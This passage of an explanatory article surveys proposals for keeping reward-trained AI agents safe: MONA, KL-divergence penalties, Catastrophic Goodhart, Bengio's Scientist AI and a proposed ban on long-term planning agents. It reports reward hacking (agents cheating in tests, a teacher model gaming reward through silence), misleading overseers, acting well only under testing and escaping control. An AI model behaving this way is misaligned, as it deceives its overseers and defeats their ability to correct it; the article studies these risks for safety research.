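MONA conflicts with Silver and Sutton's proposal. They want measured consequences to replace human prejudgement, whereas MONA protects against cheating only if the overseer judges each step before seeing its consequences. Under MONA, their health agent could still recommend months of hard exercise, because a doctor could predict the benefit. But if a treatment's early steps looked pointless to every doctor, the agent couldn't discover it through years of trial and error.

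Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. Their example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because an overseer wouldn't have approved of it. The researchers think MONA could still produce superhuman agents, since people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made themselves. But the researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because developers can usually still detect when those systems cheat.

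The method also does not prevent some kinds of cheating, such as flattering a user in a single step or misleading the overseer about the step being taken. Developers would therefore have to make each step small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it cannot do serious damage, which may be difficult with a very capable agent. If the agent had picked up a goal of its own elsewhere in training, it might still plan ahead to achieve it.

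The overseer's quality also matters. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the camera test with one that had learned from examples.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows are from the original team's data. The agent in the last row didn't cheat, but it usually didn't do the task either. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath's experiment is too small to show whether more training would have improved the agent's performance or revealed new ways to cheat.

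### Staying close to what people do

Developers of language models already use another restraint, the penalty for drifting from an earlier model, called the base policy. They usually measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the base policy and π the policy in training, this is

KL(π‖π₀) = sum over all answers of π(answer) × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

If the base policy gives an answer 1% of the time and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6. If the base policy would never give that answer, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit rules the answer out. This makes the penalty attractive for safety, because an agent kept close to a trustworthy person's behavior can't take any action that person would never take.

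*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets training with this penalty as a belief update, with the base policy as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. A high enough reward can therefore make even a very unlikely behavior likely, as with the model that rarely cheated at first, unless the behavior's starting probability is zero.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this is a problem. Developers don't have a trustworthy person's actual policy, so they use a model that predicts what people do. A careful predictor almost never gives anything a probability of exactly zero, especially in a new situation. For example, before 2030 begins, two descriptions of people fit all the evidence equally well:

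- people go on behaving as they always have
- people behave as they always have until 2030, then do whatever earns the agent the most reward

The second description is absurd, but no record from before 2030 can refute it. An ideal predictor considers it less likely only because it is longer. Each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it halves its probability, so if the addition took 100 bits, the predictor would still give it a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. An agent that behaved as the second description says would have a total divergence of about

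log(2¹⁰⁰) ≈ 69

The agent incurs that total only once, so it averages 0.00007 per action over a million actions, and the agent could seek reward throughout. More human data would barely help, because there will always be simple events that haven't happened yet.

The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model, Mixtral. It played a teacher talking to a student and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the total divergence to 10 or 20 over each conversation. The teacher learned to say almost nothing, and the student often said nothing in reply. The scoring program rated this silence as neutral, and the short exchanges left room for more rewards.

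Under a limit of 10, an agent can always do something the base model would do in only about one conversation in 22,000. The researchers doubted that real teachers stay silent even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model's imitation of it. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations, it chose the original model's over those of the agent with a limit of 10 about 85% of the time. The experiment showed that an agent can switch to very unhuman behaviour with a small, mostly one-off increase in its divergence from the base model. However, silence in a classroom is harmless, and the experiment didn't test whether the best way to earn reward is usually simple, which the theorem's more alarming conclusions require.

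The penalty can also block good ideas. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a person playing Move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. A program certain to play it would have a divergence of log(10,000) ≈ 9.2 on that move, close to the limit that allowed the silent teacher. The penalty measures how unusual an action is, so a brilliant move can get the same penalty as a bad one.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious imitator, which considers every plausible description of a person and assigns each action its lowest probability under any of them. If the chance of a person sending a threatening email is 2%, 1% and 0% under three descriptions, an equal average would be 1%, but the cautious imitator would use 0%. An agent with a limit on its divergence from this imitator could never send the email. When the descriptions differ too much for the imitator to act, it would ask a person for help. In theory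 it asks less often over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the researchers expect this approach to limit what a superhuman agent could achieve.

The penalty can fail for another reason, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had identified a few months earlier. Suppose one answer in a million is useless but the reward function overrates it by a million points. An agent that gave such answers once in a thousand times would raise its average reward by about 1,000 without becoming more useful, and the divergence would be only about 0.006. This happens when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured didn't seem to have this problem. Rewards based on profits, sales or likes might, because a few extreme values often dominate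 such measures.

No later work seems to address Cohen and colleagues' result directly. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar answers. In its experiments, a policy trained on this reward did better without the divergence penalty than with it. This helps where a learned model provides the reward, but it wouldn't stop an agent from shaking a step counter to raise its reward.

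An agent that learns without human data has no human-like base policy to stay close to. Its developers could train a separate model of human behaviour and penalise the agent for departing from it, but that would require the human data they set out to avoid.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a design for an honest predictor, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., July 2026) set out a mathematical argument for the design's safety.

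The system would learn from human text without imitating it. Software would first record who made each claim and when, turning "the bank is safe" into "the bank's director said in May that the bank was safe". The predictor would then learn to estimate the probability that the bank really is safe. It would likewise treat a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off as evidence about the story's author, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue the story and might learn to beg as well.

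Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. If a predictor were rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true, it might learn that forecasting a bank's collapse frightens customers into withdrawing their money, which makes the bank collapse. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of data, so it would gain nothing by influencing events. Before releasing an answer, separate software would use the predictor to estimate how likely the answer was to cause harm, and withhold it if the risk was too high.

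The safety argument is that a predictor could cause serious harm on purpose only by giving misleading answers to many questions in a coordinated way. If a disaster required 20 specific wrong answers, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability of getting all of them would be

0.1²⁰ = 1 in 100 billion billion

But if one mistaken belief caused all 20 errors, the probability could be close to 10%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that dangerous predictors are rare among those training could produce, and that training does not favour them. The proof depends on these assumptions, though they do argue for them. They also exclude misuse, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The whole design relies on software that labels human text, but they specify what this software must achieve without providing a finished method.

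The main drawback is that the predictor can't learn by trying things and being rewarded for the results, which is how Silver and Sutton expect AI to make its greatest discoveries. It could still suggest hypotheses and predict the outcomes of experiments for people to carry out. Other software could use it to choose actions, but this could bring back the danger. A program that repeatedly used the predictor to find the action that would make the most money, and then took that action, would be an agent with a goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't rule out such uses, and rely on a guardrail to block harmful actions.

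The predictor could also supervise agents that other companies build. If an agent proposed installing a software update, for example, the predictor could first estimate the likely consequences. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent checks and operational controls. The predictor would be least reliable with an agent that had learned without human data, because it would have to assess strategies that appear nowhere in its own data.

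LawZero now has much more money and computing power to test the idea. In July 2026 Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the main components at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the organisation will use the C$300 million to hire researchers, open a Berlin office and set up its own computing in Canada. These resources bring an experiment closer, but they aren't evidence that a trained system would be both honest and competitive with ordinary AI.

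### Forbidding agents that nobody can test

If none of these methods is ready in time, governments could stop developers from building the most dangerous agents. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes this for long-term planning agents, which choose actions for their effects far into the future. The paper argues that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that testing a sufficiently capable one probably wouldn't reveal this. A test realistic enough to fool the agent might give it a real chance to escape.

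They therefore want to ban sufficiently capable long-term planning agents outright and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Developers would also have to report relevant work to the authorities. This would sacrifice more capability than any of the technical methods, because it would rule out the most ambitious agents that Silver and Sutton have in mind. A chess program also plans ahead, so regulators would have to decide how capable an agent must be before the ban applied. Too low a limit would ban useful tools, but if it were too high, the first agent to cross it might already be able to resist the regulators.

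Existing laws don't go this far, and they might not cover every agent trained without human text.

| Law | What it covers | How such an agent might fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use the ability to generate language, images or video as a rough test |
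| California's SB 53 | General models trained on "a broad data set" with more than 10²⁶ operations | It is unclear whether experience in a simulated world counts as a broad data set |

Neither law requires the training data to come from people. A superlearner that could write and do many kinds of work would probably count as a general-purpose model in Europe, but one that learned only to move and build things might not. The AI Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it might not apply to a company that spent years training an agent privately. Britain, where Ineffable is based, has no general law on AI. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take on their own, a test that wouldn't depend on what they had learned from.

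OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that depend mainly on what a model can do, so they could apply to an agent trained without human data. But each framework covers only the company that wrote it, which can change it. Ineffable's public statements about benefiting humanity don't specify any ability that would make the company stop.

Even when these laws and frameworks apply, they rely heavily on developers to assess their own models and report the risks. Self-assessment works poorly for an agent that behaves well only during tests, so Cohen and colleagues also want controls on production. Controls on specialised chips would be much harder to enforce if Oak Lab built a capable agent that ran on 20 watts.
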